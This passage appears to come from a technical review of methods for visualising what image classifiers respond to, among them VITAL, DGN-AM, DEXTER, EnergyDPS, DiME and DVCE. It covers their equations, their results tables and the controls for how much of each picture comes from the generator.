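Classification by CLIP is the most independent of these measures, and VITAL leads on it by a wide margin. DeepInversion does worse here than in Yin and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the other ImageNet classifiers used there share weaknesses that CLIP lacks. On ViT-L-16, CLIP classified VITAL's images correctly more often than real photographs. The images are hardly more realistic than photographs, so they are probably more typical of their classes.

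MACO's figures are surprisingly low. Here, ResNet-50 recognised only 29% of the images that MACO made to maximise that network's own logits. In Fel and colleagues' tests, other networks recognised at least 82% of the images that MACO made from a related ResNet. The networks, image sizes and optimisers differed, so MACO may depend heavily on its settings.

Görgün and colleagues also recruited 58 volunteers, who rated how well images matched ten class names, rated how well other images matched the reference patches for ten inner neurons, and described nine images in their own words. VITAL came first in all three tasks. The ratings against reference patches favour VITAL by design, because its loss rewards resemblance to those patches. The free descriptions are better evidence. Their median similarity to the true class name, measured with text embeddings, was over 0.2 higher for VITAL than for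 MACO or DeepInversion.

A second study gave 42 people the same kind of guessing task as in the MACO study. For classes, participants gave 100% correct answers with both VITAL and DeepInversion, compared with 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. If each method received 42 answers, which would fit these percentages, VITAL beat MACO by three answers. For inner neurons, participants were correct 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues report no control group without visualisations. In a pilot for the MACO study, such a group got 83% right because the hidden part was often just background, so Fel and colleagues made the task harder.

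VITAL fails most visibly on complicated scenes, such as those for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner". Its images of a Persian cat and a husky have unrealistic structure, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to the loss of local detail in distribution matching. For ViT-L-32, the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" don't clearly show the animals. Even the good images look more like paintings than photographs.

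### The network's preference or an average of the references

VITAL's loss has no term for the target-class score, although Zhou and colleagues list the method under activation maximisation. The class enters only through the choice of references. Without added relevance weights, the loss for ResNet-50 does not use the layer that turns the last embedding into logits. Changing that layer's weights so that the network misclassified every dog would therefore not change the dog image that VITAL produces from the same references and starting noise.

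VITAL's near-perfect accuracy on ResNet-50 is weak evidence that its images show what the network responds to. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes the logits as a linear function of those averages. If a generated image matched the references perfectly at that block, its logit for every class would equal the references' average logit for that class. Consistent with this, the network gave VITAL's tiger a probability of 0.861, close to the 0.863 for ImageNet tigers, and gave DeepInversion's tiger 0.998.

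Görgün and colleagues also changed the references for ResNet-50:

| References | Explained network, % correct | FID | CLIP, % correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 training images | 99.5 | 40.3 | 57.6 |
| 50 training images | 99.9 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| 100 training images | 99.8 | 59.3 | 65.7 |
| Test images | 99.3 | 65.9 | 61.6 |
| 5 images from other classes added | 100.0 | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| 10 images from other classes added | 99.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
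| 20 images from other classes added | 99.9 | 113.3 | 47.3 |

Adding 20 wrong images cut CLIP's accuracy by 19 percentage points, but the explained network still labelled almost every generated image correctly. The generated images clearly follow the references, and the network's own accuracy can't be used to detect bad ones. Görgün and colleagues interpret the gradual decline as robustness, but we would also expect it if the method were averaging.

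Increasing the number of reference images from five to 50 made the generated images easier for CLIP to recognise but worsened the FID, probably because five references keep some of their individual variety, while 50 blend into a standard example of the class. When Görgün and colleagues drew the references from separate clusters within a class, the generated images reflected those clusters.

The explained network still influences the result. The generated image has to match only what the network's layers encode, so a detail that none of them encodes need not appear. But Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of convolutional networks retain photographically accurate information about an image, including much that may not affect the network's decision. VITAL's class images are perhaps best understood as showing how the network represents typical members of a class.

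Adding relevance weights makes the images reflect the network's decision again. The weighted image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of its spores, while the unweighted one also had a stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. The class results in the tables come from the version without relevance weights.

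For inner neurons, the network has more influence, because the neuron's activations select the patches and the relevance weights filter them. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 neurons by comparing generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. VITAL's images produced higher activation than the photographs about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO's, although MACO explicitly maximises activation. VITAL's images thus activate the neurons about as strongly as the best real examples. However, if a neuron also responds to something that never appears in the training images, no reference patch will contain it, and VITAL has no term that would lead the search to it.

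## Image explanations drawn from generative models

Penalties and reference statistics only discourage implausible images. An image generator can exclude most of them, because the search adjusts the generator's input and so can reach only images that the generator can produce. The first such methods used generators trained much like GANs, and recent ones use diffusion models.

### Searching a generator's input

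Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, called their method DGN-AM. Its generator $G$ turns a code $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. The program looks for the code whose image gets the highest score:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[\, s_c(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert \,\big]$$

The penalty on the code's length was small, with $\lambda = 0.005$. Keeping each number in the code within a range set by its values on real photographs also substantially improved the images.

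The codes are embeddings from a late layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. $G$ learned to reconstruct photographs from these embeddings, with a GAN's critic to make the results look real. Generators trained on codes from earlier layers produced images full of repeated fragments. A late code describes the whole image, but each number in an early code describes only a small patch, so the search has to adjust patches all over the image without information about whether the image should contain one robin or four.

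A generator trained on ImageNet also worked well for a network that classifies scenes, but the images got worse as the explained network's architecture differed more from CaffeNet's. ResNet-50 gave poorer images than CaffeNet even though it is a much better classifier, so an unclear image may reflect a mismatch with the generator rather than an unclear concept in the network. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by judging the images, and they found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was.

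### A step towards the class, a step towards the data, and noise

DGN-AM's images showed little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, almost all of them were close-ups of a single plant against a green background, much like the photographs that activate the class most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, obtained more variety by learning a prior for the codes and adding noise to the search. Their update rule is the sampler described earlier, applied to codes instead of pixels:

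$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p_c(G(h_t)) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(h_t) + \epsilon_3 z_t$$

The middle term needs the gradient of the log density of real codes. Nobody knows that density, but a denoising autoencoder can estimate its gradient. This is a network $R$ that receives a code with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added and learns to return the original. Many originals could have led to the same noisy code $\tilde h$, and the answer with the smallest expected squared error is their average, $\mathbb{E}[h \mid \tilde h]$. The density of noisy codes is

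$$p_\sigma(\tilde h) = \int p(h)\, N(\tilde h;\, h, \sigma^2 I)\, dh$$

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $\tilde h$ multiplies it by $(h - \tilde h)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p_\sigma(\tilde h)$ turns the integral into an average over the possible originals, so that

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde h) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h \mid \tilde h] - \tilde h}{\sigma^2} = \frac{R(\tilde h) - \tilde h}{\sigma^2}$$

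The denoiser's correction therefore points towards more common codes. For example, if the data follow a standard normal distribution and $\sigma = 0.5$, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8. At $\tilde h = 2$ it returns 1.6, which gives an estimated gradient of $-0.4/0.25 = -1.6$. The true gradient of the log density there is $-2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the estimate is $-1.98$, and it approaches $-2$ as the noise shrinks to zero.

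If $\epsilon_1$ is zero, the rule produces images of no particular class. If $\epsilon_2$ is zero, only $G$ keeps the search near the data. If $\epsilon_3$ is zero, different starting points often lead to the same image. Raising $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ together makes the sampler move more quickly from one kind of image to another. DGN-AM is the case where $\epsilon_3 = 0$ and a Gaussian replaces the learned density.

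In one version, Nguyen and colleagues set $\epsilon_1$ to 1 and the other two to $10^{-5}$, with the factor $\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\epsilon_2$. The prior weight $\lambda$ is then $10^{-5}\sigma^2$. Unless the training noise was enormous, these settings gave the class evidence far more weight than Bayes' rule would.

That version explored faster than one working directly on pixels, but its images were no better than DGN-AM's. The researchers suspected that the autoencoder modelled the codes poorly. They got better results by using $G$ to turn each code into an image and then passing the image through CaffeNet's layers to get a code back. The generated cardoons then varied about as much as random photographs of cardoons. However, the variant with the best images was trained without noise, so the derivation above does not apply to it. A perfect autoencoder without noise would return its input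 unchanged and provide no gradient, so any pull from the prior must have come from imperfect reconstruction.

### Optimising a text prompt

Stable Diffusion is a widely used diffusion model that draws images from text. *Diffexplainer* (2024) leaves its weights fixed and adjusts the prompt until the images activate a chosen class or neuron. The prompt is "soft", meaning that trainable vectors take the place of words and need not correspond to any real word. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search over real words instead, so that a person can read the prompt:

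1. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, receives a trainable vector and a sentence such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...".
2. The program picks a word for each gap, using the Gumbel-Softmax so that gradients can pass through the choice.
3. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence in four denoising steps.
4. The explained network scores the image, and the gradient passes back through the generator and BERT to the trainable vector, the only part that changes.

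The gradient is very weak after passing through so many layers, so DEXTER adds a loss that pulls each gap towards the word with the best average score so far. The explained network recognised 75.4% of the images as the target class with this loss and 11.8% without it. After the search, a vision-language model captions a set of generated images, and a second copy of the model summarises the captions in a report on what the network seems to respond to.

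The next table shows the percentage of images that the explained network assigned to the target class, for 30 ImageNet classes. In half of the classes, human annotators had marked all five of the network's most important features as context, such as the surroundings of a snorkel. In the other half, they had marked all five as part of the object.

| Prompt | Context classes | Object classes | Average |
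|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

For the object classes, the optimised prompt did barely better than the class name. DEXTER is more useful where the network relies on something the name leaves out. The low scores in the DiffExplainer row are weak evidence about soft prompts, because Carnemolla and colleagues tested captions, not the optimised vectors.

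The Waterbirds dataset offers a clearer test because its bias is known. Most of its waterbirds appear in front of water and most of its landbirds in front of land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER produced words that don't name birds: "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for "waterbird", and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for "landbird". Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to find training images with unusual backgrounds and trained a new classifier that took account of them. Its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training.

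### What a prompt can't carry

Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can steer a generator only towards images that some prompt describes. Let $q_\beta$ be the tilted distribution with the required average score. If a prompt's images have a distribution $q$ that also reaches this average, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$$

This follows from the identity behind the tilted distribution. The prompt's images are further from the data than necessary, by at least their divergence from $q_\beta$. The theorem doesn't determine how large that divergence is, and it would be zero if a prompt described the class perfectly.

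Using only real words severely restricts DEXTER's prompts. Its longest template has six gaps, and BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 entries, so the choice of words carries at most 89 bits. This may be enough to convey "lake" but not a particular curve or weave. In DEXTER's user study, 100 participants compared generated images with the image regions that a neuron responded to. They more often saw a similarity of concept or context in DEXTER's images, and of shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's.

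Zhou and colleagues also tried both methods on a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, compared with 16.5 for DiffExplainer and 15.8 for their own method. The test covered only one feature and was run by competitors, but the result fits the argument about words and shows that a soft prompt can activate such a feature strongly. The remaining objection to soft prompts is that people find it hard to tell from the images what the feature responds to.

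### Steering every denoising step

EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues' method, uses no prompt. It takes a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and uses the explained network to steer the denoising directly. A diffusion model is in effect a denoising autoencoder for many noise levels, so it too provides a density gradient, $u_i(x_i) \approx \nabla \log p_i(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the density of images at noise level $i$. Generation starts from pure noise and repeats three operations:

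1. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one, $x_i$:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)\,u_i(x_i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

2. Take an ordinary denoising step, which combines $x_i$, $\hat x_0$ and some fresh noise into a slightly cleaner image $x'_{i-1}$.
3. Run the explained network on $\hat x_0$, compute how the feature's activation $s$ would respond to a change in $x_i$, and shift the image accordingly:

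$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases, $\zeta_i$ is a step size, and $\beta$ is the strength of the tilt. The program evaluates the feature on $\hat x_0$ because the explained network was trained on few very noisy images.

Exact samples from the tilted distribution would need a different correction. Adding noise to tilted images gives a density proportional to $p_i(x_i)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_i]$, where the average covers every clean image that $x_i$ could come from. The gradient $u_i$ would therefore need the extra term

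$$\nabla_{x_i} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_i\big]$$

EnergyDPS replaces this with $\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$, so it scores one average image instead of averaging over many possible ones. The two nearly agree late in the process, when $x_i$ leaves little doubt about the clean image, but they can differ widely earlier. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, that 1% of the possible clean images have an activation of 10 and the rest have 0, and that the activation of the average image equals the average activation. EnergyDPS's correction is then a tenth as strong as the exact one. If 99% have an activation of 10 instead, it is ten times as strong.

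Unlike EnergyDPS, which needs no training, contrastive energy prediction trains a network to estimate the exact correction. It would need a new network for each feature and each value of $\beta$, which is impractical for thousands of features.

The experiments also depart from exact exponential tilting, which favors higher activations without limit, because the program switches the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. The resulting images are probably best understood as samples from the diffusion model that reach a target activation.

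### Results on DINOv3

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns, so Zhou and colleagues explained sparse features instead. They trained an extra network to express the 768 numbers at each image position in a middle layer of DINOv3 as a combination of 64 features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. These features have no labels. The table shows averages for 100 of them. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and higher is better for both. People also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept.

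| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | Seconds per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 96 |

The activations are similar by design, since Zhou and colleagues tuned every method to match the four dataset images that activate each feature most. The human ratings are the best evidence for EnergyDPS, which all four raters put first. But the raters disagreed greatly about the other methods, with one giving MACO 2.77 and another 1.02. The individual scores average 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which doesn't quite match the published averages. EnergyDPS still comes first, but the other two swap places.

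EnergyDPS's advantage in image quality depends on the measure and the layer. It barely beats DiffExplainer on NRQM. In a later layer, its lead on NRQM is large, but it beats MACO by only 0.428 to 0.427 on QualiCLIP.

Dataset search provided the target activations, but the raters did not score its images. Zhou and colleagues report that the search took 4,252 seconds per feature because the program scanned ImageNet each time. One scan could record the top images for every feature, so the running time is less of an objection for someone explaining thousands of features.

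A sampler can also show how a feature's meaning changes with its activation, which a method that returns only the most strongly activating images cannot do. For one feature, images with low activation showed green surfaces and white lines, like a tennis court, while those with high activation showed a tennis ball.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EnergyDPS is slower and uses more memory than direct optimisation. They also say that readers should interpret its explanations relative to the chosen generator.

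### Details that the generator supplies

The tilted distribution shows why the generator matters so much. If two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same score, then

$$\frac{q_\beta(x_1)}{q_\beta(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

so only the generator determines which of them is more common. Suppose that it draws 90% of its lawn mowers on grass and that the explained network ignores grass completely. Then 90% of the lawn mowers in the explanation will still stand on grass. If grass raises the score by 1 and $\beta = 1$, the share rises only to 96%. A reader can't tell these networks apart by looking at a few pictures.

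In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used the same example to argue for generated images over photographs. They wrote that if an image made to activate the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. This inference is reasonable if the search adds grass only when it raises the neuron's activation. If the generator adds grass anyway, we need to compare the image with lawn mowers the generator produces when it isn't trying to activate the neuron.

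Zhou and colleagues added a second source of guidance to EnergyDPS that rewarded similarity to a text prompt about a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the content of the images changed completely. They present this as a warning against mixing a feature's score with an outside goal. It also shows that a high activation leaves most of an image undetermined, and in ordinary use the generator fills in the rest.

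Image-quality measures can't resolve the problem, because a good generator scores well on them whatever the explained network has learned. Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to compare each image with the phrases "good photo" and "bad photo". DEXTER scored 0.94, DiffExplainer 0.89 and DGN-AM 0.74. The ranking may depend more on the generators, Stable Diffusion and the older one, than on the explanations.

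### Separating the generator from the network

One control is to replace the generator and see which details remain. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 100 features with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and the NRQM score hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations. But the face model still beat MACO on both measures, although faces are unlikely to be a suitable way to illustrate 100 random features. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether people describe the same concept from both sets of images, which would be needed to separate the generator's contribution from the network's.

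They also generated images without guidance. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, 2,000 unguided images had an average activation of 0.001. Guidance raised it to 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 at three strengths. The distance from the unguided images, measured as MMD on Inception features, was 0.32 for a second unguided set and 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 for the guided sets. So guidance from the network changes the generated images a lot. This comparison can't show which details of a guided image are due to the network, because any set of images with one theme will differ from a random assortment. For the lawn mower, the useful baseline would be unguided images that contain lawn mowers.

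DEXTER's class-name prompt is close to this baseline, since it shows how the generator itself depicts the class. Carnemolla and colleagues also started the search from misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class. The explained network then recognised 76.8% of the images, compared with 75.4% after an ordinary start. This is good evidence that the starting word doesn't matter, but it doesn't test the generator's influence, because the same generator produced every image.

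Another test added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the class-name prompt. The average share of recognised images rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, and 20 of the 30 classes improved. They interpret this as proof that the cues reflect the network's evidence. For some classes, though, the cue may only have helped Stable Diffusion draw the object the name refers to. Recognition of "space bar" images rose from 6% to 57%, and a generator given only those two words may not draw a keyboard.

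A third control is to explain a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any recognisable concept in its explanations must come from the generator or the viewer's imagination. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, but their comparison of neurons and sparse features is a partial substitute. GPT-5.4 gave the images for sparse features an average rating of 2.90 and those for single neurons 2.24. The same generator and sampler produced both sets, so the generator can't explain the difference. It may explain why even the neurons' images scored higher than MACO's images of sparse features, which GPT-5.4 rated 2.09.

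The most convincing control changes the network in a known way and keeps the generator fixed. Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes a CaffeNet trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. DGN-AM's images of this network also had swapped colours, even though its generator had learned from ordinary photographs. They also found that the generator could produce blurry and cut-up images, so it doesn't force every image to look natural. The experiment is good evidence that colours can come from the explained network. It doesn't settle whether the grass comes from the network or the generator, because both learned which objects and backgrounds go together from the same kind of photographs.

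Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, faced a related problem when they explained features inside Stable Diffusion itself. They began each search with an image generated with the feature amplified. Without this starting image, every search ended in high-frequency noise. In one case, the result still resembled the starting image and the feature's activation stayed low, so the result revealed little about the feature. In another, the starting image was a uniform pattern of grey-beige strokes, while the result had colourful strokes along one diagonal. Photographs and paintings that activated the feature shared the diagonal composition but not a subject. Comparing the starting image with the result made it possible to attribute the diagonal to the feature.

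Real images can also confirm what generated ones suggest. Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds. The researchers then used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. This confirmed, without relying on the generator, that branches alone were enough.

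## Counterfactual images that stay realistic

Removing a bird from a photograph by hand tests one guess about what a network uses. Counterfactual methods search for such edits automatically. For an original image $x$ and a target class $c$, a single objective combines the three requirements of a changed prediction, a small edit and a realistic result:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\log p_c(x') - \mu\, d(x', x) + \lambda P(x')\big]$$

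where $d$ is a distance between images and $\mu$ is its weight.

Without the plausibility term, the search usually ends in an adversarial example, because faint noise satisfies the other two terms better than any realistic edit. The shift of 0.007 per pixel value that could overturn most classifications in the earlier linear example has a Euclidean length of only about 2.7. The realistic counterfactuals in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) differed from their originals by 48 on average. A distance penalty therefore favours the noise, and more strongly as $\mu$ increases.

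A diffusion model can still produce images that change the classifier's prediction without visibly changing the object. Augustin and colleagues used a Swin transformer, an accurate but ordinary ImageNet classifier, to guide a diffusion model from a ladybug towards a weevil. The classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 99%, but the picture hardly changed.

### Searching in a generator's coordinates

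One way to discourage noise is to search over the codes of a generative model instead of over pixels. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe an example called Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, which Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues published in 2024. It uses an invertible model $G$, so every image $x$ has exactly one code $z$ with $G(z) = x$. The search starts from the original image's code and follows the gradient of the target-class score $s$. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) writes the same step for generators in general:

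$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z s(G(z))$$

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $G$. By the chain rule, $\nabla_z s = J^\top \nabla_x s$, and a small step $\Delta z$ moves the image by about $J\,\Delta z$. The image therefore changes by

$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x s$$

If $G$ stretches a direction by a factor $\sigma$, this multiplies the gradient in that direction by $\sigma^2$. A model that turns standard normal codes into data has to stretch directions in which the data vary a lot and compress those in which they hardly vary.

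Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, so that $G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, 0.1 z_2)$, and the score has the gradient $(1, 5)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, an ordinary step moves the image by $(0.1, 0.5)$, which takes it five vertical standard deviations away from the data. A step in the code moves it by $(0.1, 0.005)$. About 21 steps in the code raise the score as much as one ordinary step, and together they move the image 2.1 units horizontally but only 0.1 vertically.

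The arithmetic and the weakness are the same as for Fourier parametrisation. An invertible model has a code for every image, including adversarial ones, so the search can still reach them, though more slowly. If the vertical gradient were 500 instead of 5, it would dominate even after shrinking by a factor of 100. A generator whose code has fewer dimensions than the image has pixels can block some directions completely, but it reproduces the original only approximately, and a viewer could mistake its reconstruction errors for part of the explanation.

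Some generators hardly help. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient in the code space of an image autoencoder and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Staying on the data manifold also doesn't distinguish an explanation from an attack. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) uses nearly the same search through an invertible model to find adversarial images on the manifold, and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) mentions other attacks with the same restriction.

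### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models offer another way to edit an image: add enough noise to hide its details, then steer the denoising towards the target class. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced this approach with a method called DiME:

1. Add noise to the original image, up to step 60 of a 200-step process.
2. Denoise a copy completely, without guidance, and run the classifier on the clean result.
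3. Compute the gradient of a loss that combines the target logit with a perceptual distance from the original.
4. Use that gradient to shift the next denoising step, and repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

With the clean copies, producing one counterfactual takes $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ runs of the diffusion model. The clean copies are needed because an ordinary classifier was not trained on such noisy images, so its gradients on them are of little use. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy image, only 19.7% of predictions changed, compared with 97.9% for the full method. Noising and denoising without guidance changed 8.6%, so the generator alone accounts for a small share of the successes.

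DiME was tested on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of faces with labels for 40 attributes. The method changed the prediction for 97.6% of images for "smile" and 98.9% for "young", with FIDs of 3.17 and 4.15. DiVE, an older method that edits the codes of a variational autoencoder, had a comparable success rate but higher FIDs of 36.8 and 39.9.

Two settings determine how much DiME changes an image. The guidance strength multiplies the class evidence, so strengths of 8, 10 and 15 correspond to prior weights $\lambda$ of about 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07. A higher starting noise level gives the search more freedom to change the image.

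| Setting | Predictions changed | Pixel distance | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guidance strength 8 | 80.1% | 0.0427 | 22.93 |
| Guidance strength 10 | 88.0% | 0.0432 | 23.32 |
| Guidance strength 15 | 97.7% | 0.0446 | 25.87 |
| Start at noise step 50 | 92.4% | 0.0406 | 20.19 |
| Start at noise step 60 | 97.9% | 0.0430 | 20.94 |
| Start at noise step 70 | 99.7% | 0.0479 | 23.21 |

These FIDs come from small samples, so they are comparable only within each group of three. For both settings, higher success comes with less realism and closeness. In the lower rows, DiME uses the weakest guidance first and raises it only when the prediction doesn't change. When started from step 60, this method matches the success rate of strength 15 with smaller edits. Jeanneret and colleagues observe that too strong a gradient adds noise that the diffusion model can't recognise, which leaves artefacts in the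 image, and that these may happen to match patterns that affect the classifier.

DiME's FID is roughly a tenth of DiVE's, but DiME is only slightly better at exposing correlations. In CelebA, smiling correlates with several other attributes, and a network may use them. Jeanneret and colleagues compared the correlations among the training labels with the correlations among the changes in the counterfactuals. The total difference was 2.30 for DiME and 2.36 for DiVE. Even a perfect match would show only that the edits follow the data, since the classifier may not use every correlation in the labels.

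The same team's next method, ACE, attacks the classifier through the diffusion model. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains that the program adds noise to the current image up to a fixed level, denoises it, and gives only this filtered version to the classifier. The program then computes the gradient through the whole filter and uses it to change the image. Denoising removes most high-frequency noise before it reaches the classifier, so adding such noise has little effect on the classifier's output. At the end, the program restores the original pixels where the image changed least, and the diffusion model blends the edited parts into the rest.

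*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced ACE, describes the diffusion model as making the classifier more robust. The researchers also fooled the classifier by making changes in the real world. This is valuable evidence because physical changes don't depend on what the generator can draw.

ACE's realism scores need careful interpretation because a method that changes very little gets a good (low) FID. Split FID (sFID) avoids this by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the untouched photographs in the other half. On high-resolution CelebA faces, the FID for changing a smile was 3.21 for one version of ACE and 18.1 for DiME. The sFIDs were 20.2 and 27.7, a gap about half as large, so roughly half of ACE's apparent lead probably came from changing less of each photograph.

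### A cone around the classifier's gradient

DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, avoids DiME's repeated denoising by estimating the clean image in one step, as EnergyDPS does. It starts halfway through the noise process and rescales the class and distance gradients to fixed lengths, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers. To keep an ordinary classifier from producing adversarial changes, DVCE also uses a second classifier that has had adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered to fool it. The second classifier's gradients tend to point towards visible features of a class.

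Let $v$ be the gradient of the explained classifier and $w$ the gradient of the robust one. DVCE allows only directions within an angle $\alpha = 30°$ of $v$. If $w$ already lies inside this cone, the program follows $w$. Otherwise it follows the projection

$$P(w) = \langle u, w\rangle\, u, \qquad u = \cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$.

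In two dimensions, let $v = (1, 0)$ and let $w$ be the unit vector at 80° to $v$, so $w = (0.174, 0.985)$. Then $u = (0.866, 0.5)$ and $\langle u, w \rangle = \cos 50° = 0.643$, which gives $P(w) = (0.557, 0.321)$. DVCE rescales $P(w)$ to a fixed length, so only its direction $u$ matters. A small step along $u$ raises the explained classifier's log probability 87% as much as an equally long step along $v$.

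The printed formula fails when the angle between the two gradients is too large. At 130°, for example, $\langle u, w\rangle$ is $\cos 100° = -0.174$, so the step points along $-u$ and lowers the target probability. This should rarely matter, because vectors with so many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with two other methods on ImageNet. SVCE changes pixels directly within a limited distance, and Blended Diffusion adapts an image editor. The FIDs compare the results with real photographs of the target classes; unedited photographs of other classes score 41.5. Twenty machine-learning researchers also judged 44 counterfactuals. The last three columns give the shares they judged meaningful, realistic, and subtle but understandable.

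| Method | Euclidean distance | Average confidence | FID | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DVCE | 48 | 0.932 | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| SVCE | 26 | 0.945 | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 108 | 0.825 | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

DVCE has the best FID, but participants found only about a third of its images realistic. They rated Blended Diffusion's images as realistic more often, partly because the method sometimes left the original almost unchanged. In one case, 80% of participants called its "gorilla" realistic, but only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features.

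The images could also reveal that classifiers relied on features other than the object itself. Counterfactuals for "tench", a fish, contained human hands and faces, because many training photographs show an angler holding the fish. Adding flowers to an image raised the classifiers' confidence in "bee", even without a bee in the image.

### Which classifier the images explain

All the figures in the table come from a robust classifier explained by its own gradient, without the cone. For an ordinary classifier, the changes the viewer sees may come from the robust helper. Farid and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients while generating 100 counterfactuals. It exceeded 60° in about 98% of cases, so the projection was almost always active. Their example images also look much the same when DVCE uses the robust classifier alone, and they conclude that one can't attribute the changes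 to the explained classifier.

Augustin and colleagues give several reasons to think otherwise. They argue that for an acute angle $\alpha$, the projected direction always raises the explained classifier's score, which is true except for the rare large angles mentioned above. They chose 30° to stay close to that classifier's gradient while still producing visible class features. They also replaced the helper with two other robust classifiers, which changed the images no more than a new random seed did.

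That last test is less reassuring than it sounds, because all three helpers were trained on ImageNet with similar adversarial training and may produce the same features. The test with different angles suggests the opposite, since class features often failed to appear at 15° or less. The robust classifier's perpendicular part makes up 26% of the step's length at 15° and 50% at 30°, so the visible features seem to appear as the helper's contribution grows.

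The explained classifier still has some influence. The robust classifier's counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, contained text, while those for a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt did not. DVCE's images are probably best read as changes that come from the robust classifier and also raise the explained classifier's confidence in the target class, so a feature that only the explained classifier uses would be unlikely to appear.

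### Latent diffusion without a robust classifier

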